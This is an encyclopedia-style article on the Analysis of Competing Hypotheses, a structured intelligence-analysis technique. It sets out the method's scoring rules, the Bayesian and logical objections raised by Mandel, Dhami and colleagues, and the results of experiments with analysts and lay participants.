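# David R. Mandel and Colleagues' Critique of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

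## How the method works and the objections to its design

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for deciding which of several explanations best fits a body of evidence. An intelligence analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, rates how well each item fits each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards J. Heuer Jr., a CIA analyst, devised the method and described it in a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, a family of set procedures that American and British agencies teach their staff.

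Heuer came to analysis from operations. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, an obituary in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he feared in 1975 that his position in the agency's bitter dispute over the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko had spoiled his prospects there, and a neighbour suggested that he join a unit working on methods for political analysis and forecasting. He later set out to correct a habit he saw in most analysts, who pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and stop if it does. They usually find plenty of support, but much of it would fit other answers just as well. Psychologists call the wider tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in searching for it or in weighing it, confirmation bias. Heuer thought that most people cannot hold several hypotheses in mind and track how each item of evidence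 bears on each of them, so his method has analysts do this on paper.

Starting in 2018, the psychologist David R. Mandel, a senior defence scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) experimentally. His main co-authors were Mandeep Dhami, a professor of psychology at Middlesex University in London, and Christopher Karvetski. In their papers, they also object to the design of ACH because of its arithmetic and its definitions.

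### The eight steps

Heuer later revised the method with Randolph Pherson, whose firm produces training material for analysts, and the first experiment used their 2014 version. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, print the sheet that the participants worked from. Its steps, with some of Heuer's reasons added, are these:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, which must exclude one another. Heuer recommends a group with varied backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility. He also warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet: a well-planned deception leaves little evidence of itself.
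2. List the significant evidence, including one's own assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
3. Draw the table. Take one item of evidence at a time and go along the row, marking it consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (NA) with each hypothesis. Use a double letter where the item is particularly compelling.
4. Refine the table. Sort the items by diagnosticity, meaning how well each one separates one hypothesis from another, delete the rows that separate nothing, and merge or add hypotheses where necessary.
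5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The total is the hypothesis's inconsistency score, and the hypothesis with the smallest score is tentatively the most likely.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and explain the rejection of the unsuccessful ones.
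8. List future events or information that would support the conclusion, and others that would count against it.

Heuer explains diagnosticity with a medical comparison. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, since many illnesses cause one. His sample table considers whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement gets the same mark under every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents help distinguish between the hypotheses, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

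Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, write the ratings as numbers, from +2 for "highly consistent" through 0 for "neutral or not applicable" to −2 for "highly inconsistent". Only the negative numbers enter the score. Their example has two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +2 | 0 |
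| Item 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | +2 | +1 |
| Item 4 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | −1 |

B wins, because −1 is the smaller total of contrary evidence. Adding up all the ratings would have given A +6 and B 0.

The Heuer and Pherson version also adjusts the scores for credibility. An inconsistent item normally counts one point against a hypothesis, and a highly inconsistent item counts two. Low credibility reduces these scores to 0.7 and 1.4, and high credibility raises them to 1.4 and 2.8. A highly inconsistent item with low credibility therefore counts as much as an inconsistent item with high credibility.

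### Base rates and Bayes' theorem

Most of the objections compare ACH with the way probability theory handles the same problem. Two quantities matter there. One is the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in the particular case. The other is how much likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining them. For two hypotheses it comes down to a multiplication:

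odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

The 2018 experiment used an invented region with four tribes, of which the Dengo make up 45% of the population and the Acanda 5%. Three quarters of the Acanda and one quarter of the Dengo speak a language called Zimban. Suppose a man picked at random from these two tribes speaks Zimban. The evidence favours Acanda by three to one, but the Dengo outnumber the Acanda by nine to one, so the odds are 9 × ⅓, or three to one, that he is Dengo. In a population of 2,000, 225 of the 900 Dengo and 75 of the 100 Acanda would speak Zimban, which gives the same odds.

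An analyst using ACH would probably mark "speaks Zimban" as consistent with Acanda and inconsistent with Dengo. On that row alone, Acanda scores 0 and Dengo −1, so ACH ranks the less probable tribe first. Further evidence might correct the order, but the total never includes the base rates of 45 and 5. Dhami and colleagues state this base-rate objection more generally, saying that ACH gives no guidance on revising prior beliefs and that its results differ from those of Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely. The omission matters little when they start out about equally likely.

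Heuer's broad notion of evidence gives analysts a limited way to include base rates. Step 2 invites them to list their assumptions and background knowledge, so they could add a row that reads "the Acanda are a small tribe". But before any credibility adjustment, that row can lower a hypothesis's score by at most two points, whether the disproportion is nine to one or nine thousand to one. No step prompts analysts to add the row, and in the experiment, participants trained in ACH used the base rates less often than those who were not.

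### Discarded support and the appeal to falsification

Four of the five items in the scoring example fit hypothesis A very well, but A gets no credit for them. Heuer's reason is that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, since the same evidence is often consistent with several others. He considers solid evidence that clashes with a reasonable hypothesis much harder to find and much more significant.

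Heuer is right that evidence fitting every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. By Bayes' theorem, an item that is equally probable under each hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. But the analyst is already supposed to delete such rows in step 4. The remaining pluses should belong to items that do distinguish between the hypotheses, so Heuer's reason for ignoring pluses doesn't apply to them.

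Some of that support does affect the score indirectly, as a minus against a rival. A row that reads +2 for A and −2 for B helps A, but a row that reads +2 for A and 0 for B does not, even though the item may be much more likely if A is true than if B is. Mandel and colleagues also object that the scoring is too coarse, since the rule has only three grades of evidence (−2, −1 and 0).

How much this matters depends on how strongly negative ratings count against a hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that the evidence would appear 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the time if the hypothesis were true. Suppose also that the items are independent and that A and B are equally probable at the start. Multiplying the probabilities in each column of the example shows that the evidence as a whole is 2.8 times as probable under A as under B, so A should rank first,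 but ACH ranks B first. If −2 means 1% instead of 10%, the evidence favors B by about 3.6 to 1, and ACH ranks them correctly. Heuer's rule is therefore a passable shortcut when contrary evidence comes close to refuting a hypothesis, but it can mislead badly when contrary evidence only makes the hypothesis less likely.

Heuer calls eliminating hypotheses a fundamental precept of scientific method. He holds that one inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, while no quantity of consistent items can prove one. This view goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, and Mandel and colleagues suspect that Heuer misapplied it. Popper's asymmetry holds for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence questions seldom concern universal claims. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about one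 country at one time, and hardly any single report could falsify it outright. For some such claims the asymmetry is even reversed. One verified inspection could prove that a country has a hidden enrichment plant, but finding any number of empty buildings would not rule one out.

Heuer concedes that scientific method "obviously cannot be applied in toto to intuitive judgment". He also argues, without relying on Popper, that people naturally give too much weight to confirming evidence and so should train themselves to do the opposite. This psychological claim could be true even though the rule is bad probability theory, if the two errors roughly cancelled out. Only testing people can show whether they do.

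### What "consistent" means

Each cell of the table records a judgment of consistency, but ACH has no fixed definition of consistency. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, distinguish three things an analyst might take it to mean: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or an intuitive sense that the two resemble each other. Psychologists call the last of these the representativeness heuristic and have traced several biases to it.

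A rating can reverse depending on which conditional probability the analyst uses. In the two-tribe example, the probability that an Acanda speaks Zimban is 75%, while the probability that a Zimban speaker is Acanda is 25%. For the Dengo, the two figures are reversed. Two analysts who knew the same facts could therefore give opposite marks in the row for speaking Zimban, and both could say they had followed the instructions.

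In *Critical Epistemology for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2018), Nicholaos Jones, a philosopher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and a critic independent of Mandel's group, found that the method is also ambiguous about what it means for evidence to be consistent with a hypothesis. On a strict reading, evidence is consistent with a hypothesis unless it logically contradicts it. If every hypothesis contradicts some item of evidence, the analyst cannot tell which is more likely. On a looser, everyday reading, the two are consistent if they are, roughly, at least moderately plausible together. This allows the analyst to rank the hypotheses but leaves a great deal to individual judgment.

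This objection is the easiest to fix, and Heuer himself came close to fixing it. He suggests in his chapter that analysts might in some cases fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. In a 2013 British defence intelligence handbook, analysts are told to estimate the same probability, convert it to a score between 0 and 4, and add up all the scores, so that supporting evidence counts too. Dhami and colleagues point out that this is a significant departure from ACH, although the organisation and its analysts would believe they were using it. But an analyst who has written down the probability of each item under each hypothesis already has most of what Bayes' theorem requires, and has little reason to reduce it to −1s and −2s.

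### Three analysts who agree

Even with a shared definition, analysts could disagree about how strong an inconsistency must be to score −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts, X, Y and Z, who see the evidence in the same way and differ only in how readily they assign −2. All five items of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, and three of them count more strongly against hypothesis B.

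| Analyst | Ratings against A | Score of A | Ratings against B | Score of B | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (readily gives −2) | −1 five times | −5 | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | A |
| Y (in between) | −1 five times | −5 | −2, −2, −1 | −5 | tie |
| Z (rarely gives −2) | −1 five times | −5 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | B |

The paper's text swaps the conclusions of X and Z, but its scores give the order used here. The swap doesn't affect the argument, because differences in how the scale is used, without any difference of opinion, still produce all three possible rankings.

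Heuer calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", since some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus cannot express degrees. He tells the reader, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also values the table as a record of how an analyst reached a conclusion. Later he added that it can help colleagues understand their differences and make disagreements less personal. Comparing tables would help X and Z see that they differ in only three cells, but ACH gives them no standard for deciding who used −2 correctly.

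Relying on the analyst's judgment also creates a problem. Heuer says that if an analyst disagrees with the table, it is because the table omits an important factor, which the analyst should add. This is sensible advice for someone who has overlooked something, but it also lets someone with a favourite hypothesis adjust the table to support it. If analysts are bound by the scores, the scores' defects matter, and if they can change the scores to fit their convictions, it is hard to see how the scores guard against confirmation bias. In practice, analysts may rely on the scores more than Heuer intended. Karvetski and Mandel note that analysts typically use software from the Palo Alto Research Center, which turns ratings picked from standard lists into a numerical score for each hypothesis.

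### Splitting and double-counting evidence

Analysts must also decide what counts as one item of evidence, which Jones regards as the structural flaw in ACH. He argues that the method lacks stability because the same evidence can produce different rankings of the hypotheses. When he compares ACH with strict falsification, Bayesian reasoning and inference to the best explanation, however, he finds that it is workable, ranks the hypotheses and limits subjective bias.

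In an invented example, Hypothesis 1 has no evidence against it. Hypothesis 2 has one inconsistent item, "the army has mobilised", and scores −1. Hypothesis 3 has two and scores −2. A second analyst enters the mobilisation as three items: cancelled leave, fuel convoys and a call-up of reservists. Hypothesis 2 now scores −3 and drops to last place, though both analysts have the same information. Jones considers a rule that would always favour the more general description, but rejects it as too strong and ad hoc. He also finds selecting items by diagnosticity inadequate, because the choice of how to divide the evidence remains arbitrary.

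The convoys and the cancelled leave are also not independent, since one order probably produced both. Karvetski and Mandel observe that ACH gives no guidance on evidence of this kind. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if each were separate evidence. Analysts using Bayesian reasoning also count such evidence twice if they multiply probabilities as though the items were independent, which is a common simplification. Bayes' theorem allows them to correct for this by using the probability of the second item given both the hypothesis and the first item, whereas the ACH table treats each item separately.

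### Logic and evidence

The objections about base rates, discarded support, rating thresholds and the splitting of evidence are logical. Each rests on a worked case in which the scoring rule gives wrong or contradictory results, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. The point about Popper is also logical, but it undermines one justification for the rule, not the rule itself. These cases cannot establish how often the errors occur in practice, or whether analysts do any better without the method. Unaided people also neglect base rates and double-count evidence, so the rule may still improve on their judgment despite its defects.

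The flaws in the scoring do not settle whether the other steps are useful. Mandel and colleagues expected that ACH would not improve the accuracy of analysts' probabilities, but they thought that rating each item against every hypothesis might help analysts judge which evidence is useful. Heuer had called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Calls to test such claims scientifically were well established by then. Mandel's 2020 article *The Occasional Maverick of Analytic Tradecraft* cites several, including one by Rieber and Thomason for a national institute.

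## The experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues (2018) and Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe the same experiment, in which 50 analysts worked on a single problem with pen and paper. Dhami and colleagues examined what the analysts wrote while solving it, and Mandel and colleagues examined the questionnaire the analysts filled in afterwards.

### The design

The participants were on a regular training course at a British intelligence organisation, whose trainers asked them to take part. Their average age was 28, and they had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months, with a standard deviation of more than 29 months. This spread suggests that a few veterans probably raised the average and that most participants had served for less.

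The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to learn ACH before the experiment and to use its eight steps on the problem. The organisation's trainers taught them in a half-day session with exercises. The 25 analysts in the control group could use any approach they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

The control group's answer sheet included instructions to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, state which items were most diagnostic and explain why the alternatives were rejected. These instructions repeat the seventh step of the ACH sheet nearly word for word. The experiment therefore compared the full method with a short reminder of some of its aims, which may have narrowed any gap between the groups.

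The problem was set in an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. In the scenario, the analysts' government has captured a man at random and given him a truth serum, so his answers are accurate. The analysts had to use 12 clues to judge which tribe he belonged to, and for each clue they knew what percentage of each tribe had that feature.

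### Working the problem

The table below shows how likely each of the man's answers is if he belongs to a given tribe. Where he lacks a feature, the figure is 100% minus the percentage of the tribe that has it.

| The man's answer | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
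| Employed | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Not of high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| No political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
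| Not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

If the clues are independent, multiplying down a column gives the probability of all 12 answers together, which is about 9.3 in a million for the Acanda, 4.1 for the Bango, 8.5 for the Conda and 3.8 for the Dengo. If the tribes were equally common, Acanda would narrowly lead Conda, by 36% to 33%. Weighting each figure by the tribe's share of the population gives the Bayesian benchmark of 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo. The base rates therefore make Conda the right answer. Mandel and colleagues accept that the problem does not require the clues to be independent, but they saw no sign that the analysts considered links between them.

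An analyst using ACH must turn these percentages into ratings, and the method does not specify how. As an illustration that comes from neither paper, suppose an answer scores −2 against a tribe if its probability there is 10%, −1 if it is 25%, and 0 if it is 40% or more. All four tribes then score −7. The analyst might delete the rows for employment and social status, since both count against every tribe. That leaves Conda and Dengo tied at −3. If the analyst scores 40% as −1 instead of 0, Dengo drops to −5 and Conda ranks first.

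| Method | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem, equal base rates | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Bayes' theorem, actual base rates | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Inconsistency score, all 12 clues | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Inconsistency score, two clues deleted | −5 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| The same, with 40% scored as −1 | −5 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Supporting ratings counted too, all 12 clues | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
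| Percentages added up, all 12 clues | 570 | 520 | 570 | 530 |

So ACH can reach the right answer here, but only if the analyst happens to choose a suitable threshold. Deleting the two clues is also a mistake, because they do distinguish between the tribes. Having a job is 2.5 times as common among the Acanda and Bango as among the Conda and Dengo, and so is lacking high status. Both clues therefore favour the Acanda and Bango, the rarer pair. Deleting them happens to help because it pushes the answer towards the more common pair, much as using the missing base rates would have done.

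The last two rows show that simple alternatives to ACH also perform poorly. The first scores a probability of 90% as +2 and one of 75% as +1, which leaves three tribes tied. The second adds up the raw percentages, which leaves Acanda and Conda tied. An analyst who then used the base rates only to break the tie would choose Conda, because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda.

### How the analysts worked

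Dhami and colleagues coded each analyst's written work. In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if ACH made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below .05.

| | ACH group | Control group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | .85 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 | .31 |
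| Tied two or more tribes | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 | < .001 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | .002 |
| Conclusion matched their earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | .007 |
| Considered how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 | .001 |
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 | .034 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | < .001 |

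About a third of each group correctly named the Conda, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. ACH therefore neither raised nor lowered the share of analysts who got the right answer.

The neglect of base rates is the clearest sign that ACH training did harm. Half of the control group used base rates without being told to, but only three of the analysts trained in ACH did. The problem included these figures, so ACH, which has no step for using them, seems to have drawn analysts' attention away from them. Using base rates did not guarantee success, because on their own they point to the Dengo, the largest tribe, and analysts still had to combine them with the clues.

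The method could also plausibly have produced the ties. Dhami and colleagues attribute them partly to converting percentages to a five-point scale, and the worked example shows how easily this creates ties. A tie loses information when one tribe is several times as probable as another. But the comparison covers only the 16 control analysts who wrote conclusions about all four tribes, and they may have been more careful than the other control analysts.

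The mismatch between ratings and conclusions was less clearly harmful. Nine analysts in the ACH group reached a final conclusion that did not follow from their revised table. Heuer leaves the decision to the analyst, so some of the nine may have been following his advice, while others may have lost track of their ratings. In either case, the tables failed as a record of the analysts' reasoning, because a reader could not have reconstructed the conclusions from them.

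ACH users were also less consistent in rating the evidence. Only one of the 25 applied the same standard to every clue, against four of the nine control analysts for whom Dhami and colleagues could judge this. They argue that this inconsistency matters because consistent analysts were more accurate. Across both groups, four of the five consistent raters correctly named the Conda, against nine of the 29 others. But the reported *p* of .021 comes from McNemar's test, which here compares how many analysts were consistent with how many were correct. Fisher's exact test, which does test whether consistent analysts were correct more often, gives about .06 for the same counts. Of the 31 analysts who were consistent in adding up the evidence, 12 were correct, against two of the nine others. The reported *p* for this comparison is below .001, but Fisher's test gives about .45. The link between consistency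 and accuracy is therefore weak in these data.

### Departures from the method

Most of the analysts in the ACH group did not follow the method's central rule. Only five of the 25 chose the most likely tribe from the inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, and one counted only the consistent evidence. Eleven reordered the clues in their tables by diagnosticity, as the fourth step requires, and nine more deleted some clues without reordering the rest.

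Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own way of combining the evidence was better than the prescribed one because it discards nothing relevant. They also cite earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instruction. People may find it unnatural to ignore evidence that supports a hypothesis, or half a day of training may be too little to break the habit of counting it.

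These departures limit how well the experiment tests the objections to the scoring rule. Since four fifths of the group did not use the rule as written, its defects cannot explain most of the group's errors, and a group that followed it might have done better or worse. The experiment tests what happens when an organisation trains its analysts in ACH and tells them to use it, which is arguably more useful to an agency deciding whether to run the course.

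The control analysts invented methods that looked rather like ACH, so the two groups differed less than their labels suggest. Sixteen of the control analysts drew a table, and 14 of those put the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Twenty used some kind of scoring. Eight of these added up percentages or did something similar, and 12 gave points to the tribes that matched the man's answers.

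### Mixed results on confirmation bias

Dhami and colleagues broke confirmation bias down into five habits: overlooking alternative hypotheses, checking only whether evidence fits a hypothesis, ignoring diagnosticity (how well evidence distinguishes between hypotheses), choosing a hypothesis on supportive evidence alone, and looking only for future signs that would confirm it.

ACH users did better on the second and third habits. They marked evidence as consistent or inconsistent, while control analysts tended to mark it as more or less consistent, and more of them took diagnosticity into account. Both results are partly due to the ACH sheet, which told analysts to do these things step by step. The groups did not differ on the first habit, but the problem named all four tribes, so analysts were unlikely to overlook one. On the fourth, one ACH user and four of 20 control analysts relied on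 supportive evidence alone, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .09).

The two groups could not be compared on the fifth habit, because only the ACH sheet had a question about future indicators. Eighteen analysts listed 68 indicators, of which 22 would tend to confirm the analyst's conclusion, 19 would tend to disconfirm it and 27 could do either. The list was balanced, but the control group might have produced a similar one if asked.

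The problem was poorly suited to eliciting confirmation bias. The analysts had no reason to favour one tribe at the outset, and they received all the clues together, so they had no time to become attached to an early impression. Few analysts in the control group showed the bias in its classic form, which left little for ACH to correct.

### The probabilities

After finishing the problem, every analyst gave a probability from 0% to 100% that the man belonged to each tribe, then that he was friendly and that he was hostile. Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between these answers and the benchmark. The error was 26 percentage points for ACH users and 21 for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .14). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so the result is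 compatible with either a small benefit or sizeable harm.

Both groups did badly. The average analyst in each group had a larger error than someone who ignored all the information and answered 25% for each tribe (about 0.13), or someone who just gave the base rates (about 0.10). Random numbers would have had an error of 0.33.

Much of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall. The man must belong to exactly one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should sum to 100%, but they summed to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The difference between the groups is not significant either (*p* = .13). When the same analysts judged only "friendly" and "hostile", their probabilities summed to close to 100% (95% and 98%). The inflation appeared when they judged four options, a pattern known from other studies as the unpacking effect.

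The inflated totals account for nearly all of the accuracy gap. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four answers to sum to 100%, the difference between the groups shrank to 0.01. ACH is meant chiefly to rank hypotheses, and there was no sign that it made the analysts' rankings worse. Their order correlated with the correct order at .29 in the ACH group and .24 in the control group, where 1 would be a perfect match (*p* = .78). Later summaries have been harsher. Dhami, Belton and colleagues wrote in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) that these data indicated ACH might also increase errors in rank order, although the ACH group's correlation was slightly higher. Karvetski and Mandel described the ACH analysts as less coherent and marginally less accurate, but did not mention that neither the gap in the totals nor the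 gap in accuracy was statistically significant.

Mandel and colleagues concluded that analysts "left to their own devices performed better" than those who used ACH. That is true of the averages in this sample, but a *p* of .14 does not justify the same claim about analysts in general. Their other conclusion, that ACH failed to improve accuracy, is better supported, since no measure of accuracy showed a significant gain.

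### A skill that did not carry over

The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each clue was, apparently because they had marked each clue against every tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared all the analysts' ratings of the clues with probability gain, which is how much a clue improves the chance of naming the right tribe. With no clues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises that to 58.5%, because one would then guess Dengo if he is and Bango if he isn't. Learning whether he uses social media adds nothing. The ratings correlated with probability gain at .68 in the ACH group and .17 in the control group (*p* < .001), a very large difference that the researchers had predicted.

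ACH did not make the analysts' probabilities more accurate. In the control group, analysts who rated the clues well also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), but in the ACH group there was almost no relationship (−.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that working row by row helps people assess evidence, but that ACH then gives them only a crude sum for turning their assessments into a judgment about the hypotheses. This fits the results, though most of the group did not use that sum as prescribed. The weak correlation may also be due to nearly all the ACH users rating the clues fairly well, since a skill in which people hardly differ cannot predict much about how they differ in accuracy. The difference between the two correlations has a *p* of about .25, so it could easily be chance. Mandel and colleagues had not expected it and called for a replication.

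### One problem and 50 people

All these results come from one problem with one correct answer. Because its base rates were far from equal, the problem is a fair test of a known weakness of ACH but a poor guide to how ACH performs when base rates are nearly equal. Supporters can also object that real intelligence seldom comes as exact percentages.

The papers compare the groups on well over a dozen measures, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. The difference in ties would remain significant after almost any correction for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction, the base-rate result would be borderline, and the mismatch between ratings and conclusions would probably not be significant.

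The sample was too small to settle the question of accuracy. An experiment needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 25 in each group, the chance is about 40%. The researchers could not add more analysts, because the organisation changed its training programme.

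## Other experiments and the 2024 review

Intelligence analysts rarely face problems like the one with the four tribes. Their sources may be mistaken or lying, and reports tend to say "likely" instead of 75%. Karvetski and Mandel accept that sceptics could dismiss the earlier experiments for this reason. Exact and perfectly accurate figures let researchers calculate a right answer, but they make the task less like the work for which agencies teach ACH.

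One reply is that a method that fails on easy problems is unlikely to help on hard ones. This is persuasive about the scoring rule, which ignores base rates and supportive evidence however vague the evidence is. It is less persuasive about the table, which Heuer designed for people who cannot keep everything in mind. Twelve clues on a sheet of paper put little strain on memory, so an easy problem cannot rule out that ACH is most useful when evidence is abundant and unstructured.

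### Gang members and street artists

Karvetski and Mandel designed an experiment with more realistic evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian citizens with university degrees through an online panel to play analysts at a federal law-enforcement agency. The participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist with no gang ties in each of six cases. They had a background check, which called one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each claim had a grade from the Admiralty system, which NATO uses, with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A1 is the best grade. F3 means that the source's reliability cannot be judged and the information is "possibly true".

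Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence instead of accuracy because no one can determine the right answer from evidence like this. Before the cases began, participants assigned their own probabilities to the labels. On average, they took "likely" to mean 68% and expected an A1 informant to be right 83% of the time. The researchers could then calculate what Bayes' theorem implied for each person.

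They randomly assigned participants to use ACH or no set technique. ACH users rated each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low, marked how consistent it was with each hypothesis, and added up the scores supplied by the online form. The sample case works like this:

| Evidence | Score of "gang member" | Score of "street artist" |
|---|---|---|
| Background check: "likely" a street artist | −2 | 0 |
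| F3 informant: a street artist | −0.5 | 0 |
| A1 informant: a gang member | 0 | −4 |
| Inconsistency score | −2.5 | −4 |

ACH therefore favours "gang member". For the same case, take a participant who thinks that "likely" means 75%, that an F3 informant is right 55% of the time and that an A1 informant is right 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives:

odds of street artist = (0.75 ÷ 0.25) × (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.19

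Bayes' theorem gives a 16% chance of a street artist and an 84% chance of a gang member, so both methods favor the gang member. But the ACH result is fragile, because if the analyst had rated the background check high on both credibility and relevance, the check would have scored −4 instead of −2, and "street artist" would have won with −4 against −4.5 for "gang member." Under Bayes' theorem, the check would have to be about 94% certain to reverse the order.

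Across the six cases, ACH gave no significant advantage on any test of coherence. Participants in the two groups were about equally likely to choose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable, doing so 74% of the time overall. Both groups gave probabilities that summed to more than 100%, by an average of 13 to 21 points depending on the strength of the evidence. They agreed with Bayes' theorem about the likelier hypothesis 65% of the time. They were also much too cautious. After the researchers adjusted each pair of answers to sum to 100%, the answers were an average of 13 points from an even split, compared with 33 points for the Bayesian figures.

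ACH users may have been slightly less reliable. The cases came in mirrored pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so a consistent person would give "gang member" in one case the same probability as "street artist" in the other. These answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it. The difference is small and not quite statistically significant (*p* = .051), although Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group as less reliable without qualification in their discussion.

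Karvetski and Mandel also examined how ACH users treated worthless evidence. An informant who is right half the time gives no information about which hypothesis is true, so the informant's claim should get the same consistency rating under both hypotheses. But participants leaned towards whatever the informant had claimed. Karvetski and Mandel estimate that such evidence carried about 32% of the weight of fully informative evidence, so three worthless informants could roughly cancel out one perfect informant. They cannot show that ACH caused this, because the control group did not rate the evidence for consistency. The figure may also be too high. If participants' initial estimates of reliability were noisy, the measured link between reliability and weight would be weaker, and worthless evidence would seem to count for more than it did.

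The ACH group had only a one-slide introduction to the method, though the form then guided them through it. Trained analysts might have given steadier ratings, but the sample was large. If about half the participants used ACH, the experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, far higher than the chance in the experiment with 50 analysts. A medium-sized gain in coherence is therefore unlikely, at least among beginners. But each case had only two hypotheses and three items of evidence, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people cope with a large body of evidence.

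### A Bayesian procedure does no better

In another experiment from 2020, Karvetski and colleagues compared ACH with "factorized Bayes's theorem", a procedure that breaks the theorem into parts. The 147 participants were Canadian citizens playing the role of analysts. Those who used ACH judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using it.

Neither technique improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probability judgments less coherent. Neither dealt properly with correlated evidence, and ACH users double-counted it even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that people see the same pattern in two rows of the table and copy their ratings from one to the other.

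ACH reduced accuracy more when the researchers combined several people's answers. The combined probabilities were more accurate before the participants used ACH than after, and the gap widened as the groups grew. A plausible explanation is that ACH led its users to make the same mistakes, since averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that people share.

Because the Bayesian procedure failed, this experiment does not support having agencies teach it instead of ACH, even though many objections to ACH rest on its departures from Bayes' theorem. A correct formula still depends on the judgments people feed into it. However, like the experiment with the tribes, this one used exact figures that participants were told to treat as accurate, so the realism objection applies to both techniques.

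### Sixty items about an explosion

A much earlier experiment came closest to testing ACH with abundant evidence. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a large research corporation 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Half the participants had worked in intelligence analysis, for a median of 9.5 years. Later papers usually cite the 2008 journal version, whose first author is Paul Lehner.

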